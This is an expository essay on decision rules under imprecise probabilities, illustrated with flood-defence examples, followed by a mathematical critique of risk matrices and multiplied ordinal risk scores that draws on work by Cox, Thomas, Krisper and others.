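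*Minimax regret* uses both ends of the range and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the expected cost of an option minus the expected cost of the best option at the same probability. Buying has its largest regret at a probability of 0.001, where it costs £20,000 and going without has an expected cost of £1,000, a difference of £19,000. Not buying has its largest regret at 0.05, where the difference is £30,000. The householder therefore buys.

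When the only options are full protection and none, this rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold. For a range from a to b, buying has the smaller largest regret when

C − aL < bL − C, that is, when (a + b)/2 > C/L.

The midpoint of 0.001 and 0.05 is 0.0255, just above the threshold. If the range were 0.001 to 0.03, the midpoint would be 0.0155 and the householder would not buy, although someone comparing worst cases still would.

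Other rules only exclude options. *E-admissibility* keeps every option that is best at some probability in the range. *Maximality* drops an option only if a single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. *Interval dominance* drops an option only if its best expected result is worse than another option's worst expected result. When the range is 0.001 to 0.05, all three rules keep both buying and going without.

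The rules differ more when there is a third option. Suppose the householder could also pay £11,000 for a measure that halves the expected loss.

| Rule | Full defence or nothing | Half-measure also available |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected loss | Full defence | Full defence |
| Minimax regret | Full defence | Half-measure |
| E-admissibility | Either | Full defence or nothing |
| Maximality | Either | Any of the three |
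| Interval dominance | Either | Any of the three |

The half-measure is never the best option, so it is not E-admissible. It comes closest at a probability of 0.02, where its expected cost is £21,000, compared with £20,000 for each of the other two options. It is still the choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is £16,000, against £19,000 for the full defence.

The worst-case rule can also select an option that is not the best at any probability in the range. In an example from Troffaes, the chance that a coin lands heads is between 28% and 70%, and a player chooses one of six bets. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens. The worst-case rule selects it, because every other bet has an expected gain of 2.30 or less somewhere in the range. Yet at every probability in the range, at least one of the other bets has an expected gain of 2.40 or more. Whether choosing the certain 2.35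 is a mistake depends on whether the player wants the highest expected gain at the true probability or a guaranteed decent result without knowing that probability.

Troffaes doesn't say which rule is best, but points out a useful difference between them. Under the rules that only exclude options, the list of acceptable options can shrink but not grow as the probability range narrows. The worst-case rule usually gives a single answer even in complete ignorance, so that answer alone doesn't show how little the user knows.

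Finding two options acceptable is also different from finding them equally good. A householder who was sure that the probability was exactly 0.02 would be indifferent, so a £100 discount on the defence would be enough reason to buy it. A householder who knew only that the probability was between 0.001 and 0.05 would still find both options acceptable after the discount, because it lowers the threshold from 0.02 to 0.0199, which is still inside the range.

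### The value of learning the probability

The householder could also pay to find out more. How much that is worth depends on how likely the new information is to change the choice, which cannot be worked out from the range alone.

Suppose every probability between 0.001 and 0.05 is equally likely to be the true one. The average is then 0.0255, so without more information the householder should buy the defence for £20,000. Learning the true probability would change that choice only if it were below 0.02, and the chance of that is 0.019/0.049, or about 0.388. In those cases the average probability is 0.0105, and going without the defence saves an average of £20,000 − £10,500 = £9,500. The *value of information* is therefore 0.388 × £9,500, or about £3,700. A survey that revealed the exact probability would be worth buying at £2,000 but not at £5,000.

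A survey that showed only whether the probability was above or below 0.02 would be worth just as much as one that estimated it precisely, because the choice depends only on that. Someone commissioning a survey can therefore request the simpler one, which may be cheaper.

The £3,700 figure depends heavily on treating all the probabilities in the range as equally likely. The same range could be written as one flood every 20 to 1,000 years, and someone might just as reasonably treat all those intervals as equally likely. Or they might give equal weight to each order of magnitude, so that a probability between 0.001 and 0.002 is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.02.

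| What is equally likely | Chance that the probability is above 0.02 | Choice without more information | Value of learning the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each yearly probability | 61% | Buy | £3,700 |
| Each order of magnitude | 23% | Don't buy | £3,000 |
| Each interval in years | 3% | Don't buy | £320 |

These assumptions change both the choice and the value of the survey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a similar example from climate science. How long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls are inversely related and describe essentially the same thing, but a uniform distribution over one is not uniform over the other. A uniform distribution is therefore not a neutral way to express ignorance, and an analyst who uses one should say which quantity it applies to and why.

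Some conclusions can be drawn without specifying a distribution. The value of information in this example is highest when there is a 61% chance that the probability is 0.001 and a 39% chance that it is 0.05. The average is then 0.02, so the householder faces an expected cost of £20,000 whichever option they choose. Learning which probability is correct would reduce this to about £8,400, a saving of about £11,600. A householder who wants the lowest expected cost should therefore refuse any survey that costs more than £11,600, whatever distribution they have in mind. Whether a cheaper survey is worth buying depends on the distribution.

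### What an ordering of likelihoods supports

Sometimes an expert can say only that one event is more likely than another. That comparison is enough to choose between two equally costly precautions against equally large losses, if each would fully prevent its loss and there is money for only one. It does not show whether either is worth buying. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, observe that comparisons alone leave the numerical probabilities vastly underdetermined.

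Here are two invented sets of probabilities for floods at two houses.

| Outcome in a year | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both houses flood | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Only house A floods | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Only house B floods | 0.004 | 0.23 |
| Neither floods | 0.991 | 0.52 |

Both sets rank all events in the same order, including combined events such as "exactly one house floods". But house A's chance of flooding is 0.005 in the first set, below the threshold of 0.02, and 0.25 in the second, above it.

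The ordering doesn't show how the two floods are related either. In the first set, a flood at house B raises house A's chance of flooding from 0.5% to 33%. In the second, it lowers that chance from 25% to 18%. Ibeling and colleagues explain that this information is missing because comparisons of events can express facts about sums of probabilities, but dependence between events involves products.

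Ordering events by likelihood can be enough for a decision if one of them has a known probability. The chance of drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 50 is 0.02. If an expert judges a flood at house A to be less likely than drawing that ball, the defence is not worth buying, and nobody has had to estimate the flood's probability. According to *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used a similar idea in the 1930s to derive numerical probabilities from comparisons with equally likely auxiliary events. Later authors suggested imaginary coin tosses for the same purpose.

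An ordering can also be inconsistent with every possible set of probabilities. De Finetti proposed a few conditions that a sensible ordering should meet. It should be transitive, so that if A is more likely than B and B is more likely than C, then A is more likely than C. It should rank uncertain events above the impossible and below the certain. The last condition, *quasi-additivity*, is that adding the same event to both sides of a comparison should not change the result, provided that event can't happen together with either side. For example, if a fire is more likely than a flood, "fire or burglary" should be more likely than "flood or burglary", assuming at most one of the three can happen.

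In 1949 de Finetti conjectured that any complete ordering of a finite set of events that met these conditions would fit at least one set of probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved the conjecture false in 1959. Their counterexample has five outcomes, a to e, exactly one of which happens, and includes these four judgements:

- "a, c or d" is more likely than "b or e"
- "a or e" is more likely than "c or d"
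- "b or c" is more likely than "a or d"
- d is more likely than "a or c"

The judgements are part of a complete ordering that meets all of de Finetti's conditions, but no probabilities fit them. The left-hand sides add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e, and so do the right-hand sides. If probabilities fitted the judgements, each left-hand side would be larger than its right-hand side, so this sum would have to be larger than itself.

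Someone with these beliefs could lose money. Suppose they hold four tickets, each of which pays £1 if the event on the right of one of the judgements happens. They would pay a small fee to swap each ticket for one that pays £1 if the event on the left happens. After four swaps, the new tickets will pay the same total as the old ones whichever outcome happens, so the person will have lost the fees. Snow describes a version without fees, in which the person merely thinks the new tickets have better prospects, and calls it less dramatic than the sure loss in the usual betting arguments for probability.

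A theorem that Ibeling and colleagues credit to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg and to Dana Scott (1964) shows that this is the only other way an ordering can fail to fit any set of probabilities. Suppose two lists have the same number of events, and each outcome belongs to as many events in one list as in the other. If each event in the first list is at least as likely as its partner in the second, the events in every pair must be equally likely. A complete ordering that meets the basic conditions and passes this test for lists of every length fits at least one set of probabilities.

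Most real rankings of risks are incomplete, because nobody has compared every pair of combinations. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) deals with such partial orderings and treats "more likely" and "at least as likely" as separate judgements. An analyst can check a ranking for consistency by using linear inequalities to look for probabilities that satisfy all the judgements. Finding such probabilities would show only that the ranking is consistent, because very different probabilities can fit the same ranking, as the flood table shows.

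### Whether a rational belief can be imprecise

Some experimental subjects make choices that break quasi-additivity even in a simple case. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the problem in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red is one third. But they would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know the chance of "blue or yellow" is two thirds. The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than blue, while the second suggests the opposite, since both bets include yellow.

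The worst-case rule fits both preferences, whereas no single set of probabilities does if people want the best expected payoff. The chance of blue could be as low as zero, and the chance of "red or yellow" as low as one third, so under this rule the bets with known chances are better in both pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these preferences recur across many experiments, though some studies find them less common than researchers usually suppose. It also describes another explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage. The choices alone therefore don't prove that people have imprecise beliefs or show whether such beliefs are rational.

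The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin based a decision rule on these preferences. As Weirich explains in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, the decision-maker starts with every probability that the evidence allows, discards those with too little support, and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. Suppose a long river record supports probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, and only a crude old map supports higher ones, up to 0.05. A householder following the rule buys the defence only if they keep the map's probabilities. Gärdenfors and Sahlin let each person's attitude to risk determine how much support a probability needs, so two people with the same evidence can follow the rule and choose differently.

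Weirich prefers a more permissive rule from the statistician I. J. Good, which accepts any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Weirich counts people's dislike of poor evidence as part of the outcome. If relying on a doubtful estimate bothers the householder as much as losing £2,000, that amount is added to the cost of going without the defence, and the threshold falls to 0.018. With a probability range of 0.001 to 0.05, both options would still be acceptable.

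The argument for imprecise belief doesn't depend on Ellsberg's urn. Peter Walley held that beliefs based on little evidence should be indeterminate to reflect that. Isaac Levi thought a precise judgement can be unwarranted and arbitrary even after clear and careful thought. James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses and someone who knows nothing about a different coin might both say 0.5, but the first has much more evidence. Unlike a single number, a range can show this difference.

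Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference appears in how people learn. One more toss should hardly change the first person's estimate but might change the second person's a lot. This is a good reply about learning, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the first coin. The width of a range isn't a reliable measure of evidence either, since two equally good witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range even after giving a lot of evidence.

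The main argument against imprecise belief comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Elga's claim is about perfectly rational people with unlimited computing power, and it allows two such people to have different probabilities on the same evidence. What it rules out is a perfectly rational person whose own belief is a range. The argument uses two bets on an uncertain event H, such as rain tomorrow:

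- Bet A loses $10 if H happens and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if H happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

You know that you will be offered A and then immediately B, and that you will learn nothing about H in between. You care only about money and value every dollar equally. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, because you win one and lose the other, while refusing both gives you nothing. Elga concludes that a rational person must accept at least one.

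Someone with a single probability p always accepts at least one of the bets. The expected gain from A is 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and the expected gain from B is 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions. If your probability is instead a range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gain runs from $12.50 down to −$5 for A and from −$7.50 up to $10 for B. A permissive rule lets you refuse each bet when it comes, so you may refuse both and miss the certain $5 you would get by taking both. Levi accepted this consequence for a similar case, and Elga admits he has no further argument against people who accept it.

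Elga then considers ways to keep the range but avoid this result, such as treating the range as its midpoint, 0.45, and accepting both bets. Elga objects that this produces exact prices for bets, which are as hard to justify on vague evidence as an exact probability. The objection also applies to the minimax regret calculation for the flood defence, which reduces to using the midpoint, but it is weaker there if the householder adopts the midpoint as a convention for making decisions and does not claim that the evidence supports it.

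Refusing A could also narrow your range to 0.6–0.8, and you would then accept B. Elga replies that refusing a bet on rain is not evidence about rain, so it shouldn't change your opinion of the weather.

A more natural response is to decide, when you refuse A, that you will accept B, and then stick to that plan. Elga compares this with being offered only B. B's possible winnings and losses are the same in both cases, and you care only about money, so it seems odd that you may refuse B in one case but not the other. Elga makes the same objection to judging the two refusals as a sequence, in which each refusal is acceptable but the pair is not. Defenders of planning answer that people who keep to their plans can do better overall than those who reconsider at every step. I find it hard to see why a planner should give up a certain $5 because the last step looks optional on its own.

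Some rules for imprecise probabilities avoid the problem without a plan. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that the argument fails against the worst-case rule if you think ahead. If you accept A, then accepting B guarantees $5, while refusing B leaves you with a worst expected result of −$5, so you will accept B. If you refuse A, the worst expected result of B is −$7.50, so you will refuse B too and get nothing. Your first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so you accept A.

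Elga notes that this rule has its own drawback, since it can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, shows how this can happen. Someone takes a statement you know nothing about, writes whichever of the statement and its denial is true on the heads side of a fair coin, and writes the other on the tails side. You can't see which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is one half. If the coin lands with the statement facing up, it has landed heads only if the statement is true, so your probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the denial faces up. This widening of a range after new evidence is called *dilation*.

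Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $15 or losing $10. Before you look at the coin, the bet has an expected value of $2.50. After you look, its worst expected result is −$10, so you would refuse it whichever side you saw. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and foresees this would pay up to $2.50 not to look. For someone who uses a single probability, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Before commissioning a survey, a user who follows the worst-case rule should therefore ask whether it is likely to narrow the range.

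Other replies dispute Elga's argument from the two bets. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the argument falls short, and Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that it fails if imprecise belief is a form of vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. The concession about the worst-case rule defeats the claim that no decision rule can handle the bets, but each surviving rule has results that some people find hard to accept.

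This dispute has limited practical importance for someone using a risk label, because a householder who reads "low" on a map does not have an exact probability, even if a perfectly rational person would. Inventing one would not add evidence. The two bets do show, however, that judging each decision separately can waste money.

### From a label to a decision

The user first has to translate the label into bounds on the probability. If the label's meaning is unclear, the bounds should cover every plausible meaning. For example, England's public flood map and its planning zones define "low" differently, and only the map takes flood defences into account. If a house has no defences and an estate agent calls its flood risk "low", a householder who doesn't know which definition the agent is using can still say that the chance of flooding is below 1% a year. For "medium", the combined range is 0.1%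 to 3.3% a year.

The next step is to compare the bounds with the threshold. For the one-year defence, "low" is enough to decide against buying under either definition, but "medium" is enough only if the label came from the planning zones, where "medium" ends at 1% and the whole range is below the threshold. The easiest investigation is therefore to find out who published the label.

If the range still straddles the threshold, the user can consider paying for more information. The ceiling on its value is

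(C − aL)(bL − C) / ((b − a)L),

which gives the £11,600 for a range of 0.001 to 0.05. For the combined "medium" range of 0.001 to 0.033, it is about £7,700. A survey that costs more than this is not worth buying. A cheaper one may be, if it has a good chance of showing which side of the threshold the house is on.

When investigation is impossible or too expensive, the user needs a caution rule, preferably one chosen before seeing the case. The worst-case rule suits a loss that would ruin the household, and minimax regret suits a decision where overspending matters about as much as underspending. Drug regulation already has such a rule, which is to treat an "equivocal" result as positive until someone has reviewed it.

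Stating the rule in advance also keeps decisions consistent. Suppose a landlord owns two houses with the same unknown flood probability, somewhere between 0.001 and 0.05, and the same possible loss of £1,000,000. Full protection costs £20,000 at one house and £10,000 at the other. Under a permissive rule, the landlord may buy the more expensive protection and refuse the cheaper one, since each choice is best at some probability in the range. Buying only the cheaper protection instead would save £10,000 whatever the probability. Under either the worst-case rule or minimax regret, applied to each house in turn, the landlord would buy both.

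A caution rule can become very expensive if the label has no bounds. If the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst-case rule means buying any full protection that costs less than the loss, and minimax regret means buying any that costs less than half the loss. For a £1,000,000 loss, even minimax regret could justify spending £499,000 on a risk that might be negligible. An upper bound of 0.1 would reduce the most anyone should pay to £100,000.

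## Mathematical tests of risk matrices and scores

Many organisations rate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, then look up the pair of ratings in a risk matrix to get a single rating. Even when both ratings are correct, the matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Whether this can happen depends on where the matrix's boundaries lie and how it combines the ratings, so an analyst can study it without accident data.

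### How a team builds and uses a matrix

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) describes how the oil industry usually builds and uses a risk matrix. A team chooses the number of rows, columns and colours, lists what could go wrong, estimates a probability and a loss for each outcome, and finds the matching cell. Green means the risk is acceptable, yellow means the company should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means the company must act. Many teams also number the bands on each axis and multiply the two numbers to get a score.

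Their example is a well that is losing drilling fluid. Each axis has six bands. Probabilities run from 1% or less (score 1) to over 40% (score 6), and losses run from $100,000 or less (score 1) to over $20 million (score 6).

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 and 4 | 20 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 and 5 | 15 |
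| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 and 6 | 12 |

The blowout ranks last by product. For a later test, Thomas and colleagues represent the three losses by single values of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million. The expected losses are then $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million, so the scores rank the three outcomes in reverse order of expected loss.

This kind of check requires bands with numerical limits. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* also allows bands defined only in words, such as "remote". Nobody can show that a matrix built from such words ranks two risks wrongly, because the words don't specify the size of either risk.

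### Where red and green cells can go

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what a sensible colouring would look like. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is their product. Cox proposed three conditions:

- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a risk whose probability and severity both rise gradually can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
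- *Consistent colouring*: as far as a grid allows, cells containing equally large risks share a colour. Cox applied this only to red and green, because no grid can satisfy it for every colour.

These conditions leave very little choice in how to colour a matrix. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that explains the proof, starts by showing that red and green cells can't share an edge. Suppose a green cell lies to the left of a red one, and their shared edge is at a severity of 2/3 and runs from a probability of 1/3 up to 2/3. A green risk just left of the top of the edge might have severity 0.66 and probability 0.65, for a product of 0.43. A red risk just right of the bottom might have severity 0.67 and probability 0.34, for a product of 0.23, so the green risk is nearly twice as large. The same problem arises at any edge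 inside the matrix, because the product changes along the edge. A matrix therefore needs at least one colour between red and green.

Red cells can't be in the bottom row or the left column either. Cells there reach down to a probability or severity of zero, so they contain risks smaller than some of those in the green corner cell. Because of this overlap, consistent colouring makes the whole row and column green. The second row and second column then can't contain red, since a red cell there would touch a green one.

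For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours, only one colouring is left:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one such coloring. The left column and bottom row are green, the four cells at the top right are red, and the other five are yellow.

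With equal bands, the green risks in the three-by-three matrix go up to 0.33 and the red ones start at 0.44. Yellow risks range from 0.11 to 0.67, so a yellow risk can be smaller than a green one or larger than a red one. According to Thomas and colleagues, Cox meant yellow only to keep red and green apart, but the oil-industry papers they reviewed all treat it as a medium level of risk.

A matrix can meet the conditions and still be unsafe to use, because they limit how the cells are coloured but not where the bands begin and end. In the three-by-three matrix, "low probability" extends to 33%, so a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green. Few people would accept a 30% chance of losing their house.

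### How many pairs a matrix can rank

Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and gave "less than 10%" as an example. The share depends on the matrix and on how the hazards are distributed. If probability and severity are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, 5/9 of hazards in the three-by-three matrix are green and 1/9 are red. A pair can be ranked with certainty only if one hazard is green and the other is red, and the chance of drawing such a pair is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or 12%. For the four-by-four matrix, the chance is 22%.

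Real hazards are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If 60% of them were in the lowest band on each axis, 30% in the middle and 10% at the top, and the two axes were still independent, only 1% would be red and 84% would be green. The three-by-three matrix could then rank just 1.7% of pairs with certainty.

Some of this loss comes from using only the colours. A hazard in a higher band on both axes is certain to be the larger risk, whatever the colours. If hazards are evenly spread, comparing their bands in this way settles the order of 22% of pairs in the three-by-three matrix, compared with 12% using the colours. An organisation that records both bands along with the colour therefore keeps useful information without any extra assessment.

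Cox uses the term *range compression* for giving very different risks the same rating. In the drilling matrix, a loss of $21 million and a loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, both score 6. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, gives an example from aviation. The severity table in a manual from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has no level for an accident that kills one or two people, so a user would have to put it in the same category as one with mass casualties. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that range compression affects any scoring method based on ranges, not just matrices.

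Range compression matters less to someone who only wants to set aside negligible hazards. A matrix that separates green risks from red ones is enough for that, provided every green risk is small enough to ignore.

### When the ratings run backwards

For some groups of hazards, a matrix does worse than guessing. Suppose a matrix rates a risk "low" if its probability and severity are both below 0.5, "high" if both are above 0.5, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose also that more severe hazards are less likely, with probability = 0.75 − severity.

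| Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every "low" risk on this line has a product between 0.125 and 0.141, and every "medium" risk has a product of 0.125 or less. The matrix therefore ranks every pair with different ratings in the wrong order. If severities are evenly spread from 0 to 0.75, a third of the hazards are "low" and two thirds are "medium", so 4/9 of pairs have different ratings. For the other 5/9, the user has to guess and is right half the time. The user therefore ranks 28% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

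The cause is the negative correlation between probability and severity, which always add up to 0.75 here. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The matrix raises the rating when one value is large, but here a large value for one always comes with a small value for the other. If probability equaled severity instead, the same matrix would rank every "high" risk above every "low" one.

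Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect negative correlation in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices, because risk management has made the most serious harms rarer. But this doesn't always produce reversals. They tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, yet the colours were in the right order. The Epstein–Barr virus, rated yellow, had a calculated risk of 90, while the green infections ranged from 0.003 to 3. Reversals appeared only after they added four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, below the largest green risk.

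The test somewhat favoured the matrix, because the severity numbers came from the same judgements that decided each infection's column. It still shows that negative correlation is a reason to check a matrix, not proof that its ratings are wrong. The thousandfold range among the green infections is a clearer problem, because it appeared in the real data.

A reversal can also happen without any such pattern. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band, which has no upper limit and so doesn't distinguish 840 spills a week from one. The second leak then gets the higher rating because each spill is bigger, even though the first releases 52.5 pounds a week.

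All these comparisons assume that the right measure of risk is expected loss. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, objects that risk also depends on how the decision-maker feels about each outcome. Some reversals disappear for a person who especially fears large losses. On the line above, a hazard with probability 0.20 and severity 0.55 is rated "medium", although its product of 0.11 is below the 0.141 of the "low" hazard in the middle. If the harm to this person grows with the square of severity, the figures become 0.061 and 0.053, and the matrix ranks the two hazards correctly. But a special fear of large losses cannot justify rating the hazard with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10 above the same "low" hazard, because its severity is lower.

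### Why multiplying scores fails

Since ordinal scores show only order, a ranking of risks shouldn't depend on how a team numbers the bands, but a ranking by multiplied scores does. Most of the papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed give the worst band the highest number, but five give it the lowest, so that a small product means an urgent risk. Reversing the numbers in the drilling example gives scores of 5 × 1 = 5 for a blowout, 2 × 3 = 6 for severe losses and 4 × 2 = 8 for a well-control problem. The blowout moves from last place to first, although no estimate has changed.

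The algebra shows why. If the original scores are a and b on six-point scales, the reversed ones are 7 − a and 7 − b, and their product is

(7 − a)(7 − b) = 49 − 7(a + b) + ab.

The blowout and the well-control problem both have a + b = 8, so whichever has the larger ab also has the larger reversed product. A larger product means more urgent under the first numbering and less urgent under the second, so the two swap places in the ranking. Adding the scores avoids this swap, because reversing both scales turns a + b into 14 − (a + b), which gives the same order of urgency.

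Thomas and colleagues also tested the width of the bands. They kept the lowest probability band at 1% or less, made each later boundary n times the previous one, and left the loss scores unchanged. The table shows the products for values of n between 2.15 and 2.25, where a high score means a high risk.

| n | Severe fluid losses | Well-control problem | Blowout | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
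| 2.15 | 24 | 25 | 24 | Well-control problem |
| 2.20 | 24 | 20 | 24 | Fluid losses and blowout tie |
| 2.25 | 24 | 20 | 18 | Severe fluid losses |

The choice between 2.20 and 2.25 determines whether the blowout ranks joint first or last, and a matrix designer would have no reason to prefer either value. Swapping fluid losses and the well-control problem in the ranking would matter little, because their expected losses are almost equal. Misranking the blowout matters more, because its expected loss is about twice that of either.

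To see how widespread such problems were, Thomas and colleagues searched a database of petroleum-engineering papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. They removed the 120 published before 2000, then kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Dropping papers that repeated the same example left 30. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's conditions, and eight had a structure in which a yellow outcome could have a larger expected loss than the red ones. The papers also defined terms differently. For example, "frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another.

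The sample shows what the industry's advocates of matrices recommended in print, but not how often companies fixed the wrong problem. A published example may never have guided a decision, and engineers may overrule a score that looks absurd. Thomas and colleagues also checked six papers that each rated more than 15 outcomes to see whether raters avoided extreme scores. In these papers, 83% of probability scores and 52% of loss scores were in the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, 60% of scores would fall in the middle three if all five were used equally, so only the probability scores suggest that raters avoided the extremes.

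In *failure mode and effects analysis*, engineers rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number*. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) applies this method to checks before particle-beam radiotherapy, but acknowledges that multiplying ordinal ratings, or averaging them across raters, has no formal justification. It also notes that many combinations give the same number. On ten-point scales, 24 combinations give 60, including a catastrophic fault that staff would almost certainly catch (10 × 6 × 1) and a trivial one that they would almost certainly miss (1 × 6 × 10).

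Krisper asks why a hazard should count as less severe just because someone can detect it. Detection does reduce the risk if staff can still prevent the harm. Multiplying the three scores would be correct if they were a frequency, a chance of missing the fault and a loss, but they are only ranks.

Weighting the scores doesn't change how risks rank when a formula multiplies them. Wall describes a US Army matrix as multiplying 0.4 times the likelihood score by 0.6 times the consequence score, which would only scale every product by 0.24. The numbers in the matrix actually come from adding the weighted scores, so "almost never" and "negligible", each scoring 1, give 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. In a sum, the weights can change the ranking, because one step in consequence counts as much as one and a half steps in likelihood. Wall notes that the Army document doesn't explain its weighting.

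### Order-of-magnitude axes

On order-of-magnitude scales, where adding scores approximates multiplying the quantities, the possible error has a limit. Suppose each step multiplies by k, the lowest probability band starts at p₀ and the lowest loss band starts at L₀. For a risk in probability band i and loss band j, counting from zero,

p₀L₀ × k^(i+j) ≤ expected loss < p₀L₀ × k^(i+j+2).

The limits on a cell's expected loss depend only on the sum of the scores, and the upper limit is k² times the lower. If the upper end of each band is five times its lower end, the expected losses of two risks in the same cell can therefore differ by a factor of nearly 25. For example, a cell for probabilities of 1% to 5% and losses of $1 million to $5 million covers expected losses from $10,000 to $250,000. With bands that each span a factor of ten, expected losses in the same cell can differ by a factor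 of nearly 100.

The formula also shows that one risk is certainly larger than another if its total score is at least two higher. If the totals differ by one, the risk with the lower score may actually be larger, but by less than a factor of k. Such errors should be fairly rare. If probabilities and losses are independent and evenly spread within their bands on a logarithmic scale, the order is wrong for one in 24 pairs whose totals differ by one. Under the same assumptions, half of all pairs in one factor-five cell differ by less than a factor of 1.9.

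The drilling example could be scored from 1 to 3 on each axis, using probability bands of 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%, and loss bands of $1–5 million, $5–25 million and $25–125 million. If exactly 5% counts in the lowest band, as it does in the original matrix, the two scores add up to 4 for all three outcomes. The tie hides the blowout's larger expected loss, but it doesn't rank the blowout last, and it correctly shows that the three risks are broadly similar in size.

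Krisper gives another example where adding scores works better than multiplying them. A car leaks half a litre of oil a week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. Multiplying ranks the car higher, 6 to 4, although the plane leaks more oil per year. Adding gives both a score of 5. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, half the plane's 200, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year. The ranking error from multiplying is therefore worse than the paper suggests, and adding still gives equal scores to leaks that differ nearly eightfold.

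The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds up scores for severity, exposure and how well a driver could control the situation. According to Krisper, a total of 7 leads to safety level A, 8 to B, 9 to C and 10 to D, which has the strictest requirements. If every step on all three scales were a factor of ten, two hazards with the same total could still differ by nearly 1,000 times, and only a three-point gap, from A to D, would guarantee which risk was greater. Krisper also points out that the standard's examples separate "a few times per year" from "once a month or more often" without saying where six times a year belongs. This ambiguity matters because a one-point difference can move a hazard from D to C, which can halve the development effort.

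### Designing a matrix with fewer errors

A designer can prevent several of these errors by giving every band numerical limits, including an upper limit on the top one, and by setting each limit at the same multiple of the one below. If a range has to stay open-ended, the designer can flag cases that fall in it for separate analysis. PrimaTech, a process-safety consultancy, advises users to know which model of risk underlies a matrix before they assign its ratings. Someone who wants to give extra weight to disasters should therefore state the weight explicitly rather than leave it implicit in the colours. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register used a matrix with exponential scales, according to the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*.

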